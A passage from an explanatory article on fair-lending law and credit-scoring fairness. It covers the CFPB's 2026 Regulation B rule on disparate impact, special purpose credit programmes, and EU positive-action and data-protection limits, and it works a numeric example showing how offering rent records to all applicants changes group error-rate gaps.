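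The CFPB's main argument is that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws whose wording refers to the effects of an action, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such wording. Opponents, who sent most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal, pointed to a 1976 Senate report that cites *Griggs* as a guide to applying the Act. They also noted that the Act requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which implies that violations can be unintentional. One federal appeals court has held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

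The bureau also worried that fear of disparate-impact claims could push lenders to consider race when writing their policies. Equalising acceptance rates with separate cutoffs would be the crudest way to do that. Opponents replied that the bureau had given no example of this fear leading a lender to consider race. Some added that people don't compete for credit as they do for jobs or university places. That is roughly true at a large bank with spare funds, but applicants do compete when a lender has money for only 500 loans.

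Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in Washington in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the dispute will end up in the Supreme Court and says the CFPB may well win there. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts housing organisations filed the second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

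In December 2026, a lender whose credit-card score is nearly useless for one racial group does not break Regulation B by applying the same cutoff to everyone, unless it intends the resulting disparity. Mortgage lenders have less freedom, because the Supreme Court has upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. According to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict rules of their own. But for much ordinary credit, the federal rules no longer give lenders a reason to replace a weak score, and they still forbid lenders from correcting for it with separate cutoffs by race.

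### Lower cutoffs for poorer neighbourhoods

The Philadelphia study lowered the cutoff for lower-income neighbourhoods rather than for a racial group. The statute doesn't list income or address as protected characteristics, and the Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend in these neighbourhoods. But American neighbourhoods differ in race as well as income, which complicates this approach.

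The official commentary on Regulation B still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected characteristics if the lender means to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. The rule therefore covers attempts to help a protected group as well as attempts to harm one. A bank that picks neighbourhoods by income because its score predicts poorly there has a good defence, but a bank that picks the same neighbourhoods because most of the residents are black does not. Both banks would approve exactly the same people and, like the two lenders that Hardt and colleagues imagined, look identical in the data, so a court would have to examine their reasons.

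A lender that openly adopted the neighbourhood rule to narrow a racial gap would take a serious legal risk. Grouping applicants by how much is in their credit file, as Ying and Du did, would be safer, because a thin file directly explains why the score is a weak predictor.

### Special purpose credit programmes

The credit statute has one explicit exception for helping a particular group. Through a special purpose credit programme, a bank may lend to people who would otherwise be refused, and until July 2026 it could define those people by race. The CFPB (2024) gave race, national origin and sex as examples of characteristics that participants might be required to have in common. So a bank with a written plan showing the need could have used something close to a separate cutoff for one racial group.

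The current version, the CFPB's *§ 1002.8 Special purpose credit programs*, bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may use other protected characteristics, such as age, but only with evidence that each borrower would have been refused credit because of that characteristic. They must also explain why a programme without such a criterion could not meet the same need. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reports that in June the bureau also withdrew its guidance on setting up these programmes.

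The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule practically eliminates for-profit lenders' ability to offer special purpose credit programmes. That is fair of programmes based on race or sex. But the CFPB's commentary still includes suggestions of products for people who fail a lender's usual standards because they have little credit experience or have borrowed from firms that do not report to credit bureaus. The new ban on using race and sex also does not apply to non-profit lenders or to programmes that a federal or state law expressly authorises, although those programmes may still be challenged under other laws.

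### The European Union

In EU law, direct discrimination resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact. A common cutoff that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. A lender with an uninformative score would find it hard to prove that the cutoff was appropriate and necessary if a better score were available at a reasonable price.

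Under EU law, separate cutoffs need a legal basis as positive action. The directive on racial equality lets member states adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, so a bank would normally need support from national law. The EU's Court of Justice has set the limits of positive action mainly in cases about jobs for women. In *Marschall* (1997) it allowed a preference for women over equally qualified men in posts where women were under-represented, provided the employer also considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured sufficiently qualified women over better-qualified men. A lower cutoff looks more like the Swedish rule, since it accepts people whose assessed prospects are worse.

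*Badeck* (2000) is more favourable to the other remedy. The court accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where women were under-represented. An interview gives the employer more information about a candidate without promising her the job.

Data protection law is a further obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, generally prohibits using data on ethnic origin, religion or health without explicit consent or another specific ground. This prohibition does not cover sex, age or income. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added a ground for companies that build "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for scoring job applicants and borrowers. These companies could use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this was strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, would not work. They had to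 limit access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they had corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

The permission is better suited to auditing a score or searching for a better model than to using separate cutoffs. A developer can test a score on a sample of people whose ethnic origin it knows and then delete that information, but a lender that uses separate cutoffs for ethnic groups has to know the origin of every new applicant. The EU's latest consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also excludes this kind of sensitive data from creditworthiness assessments.

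### Asking one group for more

Collecting extra data about one group can itself be unequal treatment. If an American bank asked only its black applicants for rent records, even to help them, it would be considering race in an aspect of a credit transaction, which Regulation B forbids. Applicants might also reasonably disagree about whether the request was a benefit or a burden, since the records could give some people a second chance and count against others. So Reich's proposal to enrich the data on a disadvantaged group faces much the same legal objection as separate cutoffs when race or sex defines the group.

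A bank can avoid that objection by offering the same route to everybody. Regulation B already requires a version of this. A lender that considers credit history must, at the applicant's request, also consider information suggesting that the history does not accurately reflect the applicant's creditworthiness. The rule only helps applicants who know about it and ask.

In the loan example, members of A score 0.8 or 0.2 and everyone in B scores 0.5. Suppose every applicant may now submit a rent record. In both groups, and at every score, 60 per cent of the people who would repay have a good record and submit it, as do 20 per cent of those who would default. In B, 300 people who would repay and 100 who would default submit good records, so a member of B with a good record has a 75 per cent chance of repaying. At the common cutoff of 0.6, B's TPR rises from zero to 60 per cent and its FPR from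 zero to 20 per cent.

Nothing changes in group A. High scorers without a record still have a 67 per cent chance of repaying, and low scorers with a record have only a 43 per cent chance. A's TPR stays at 80 per cent and its FPR at 20 per cent, so the TPR gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 20 and the FPR gap disappears, without the lender ever asking about anyone's group.

An equal offer does not guarantee that result. At a common cutoff of 0.4, the lender used to accept everyone in B. With rent records, it would refuse the 600 people in B who submitted none, because only a third of them would repay. B's TPR would fall from 100 to 60 per cent, while A's would rise from 80 to 92. In Lazar and Vijaykumar's survey data, the gap also widened after the lender learned more about everybody.

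In Europe, asking everybody for more data can also conflict with data protection law, which limits organisations to the personal data they need. At the cutoff of 0.6, a rent record cannot change the decision for anyone in A, so the lender does not need one from them. It could instead ask everyone whose first score leaves the decision in doubt, as in Noriega-Campero and colleagues' method of questioning people one at a time. In this example, they would all be in B. A court might ask whether the rule was a disguised way of selecting that group, but the lender could answer that these are the only applicants whose records could change its decision.
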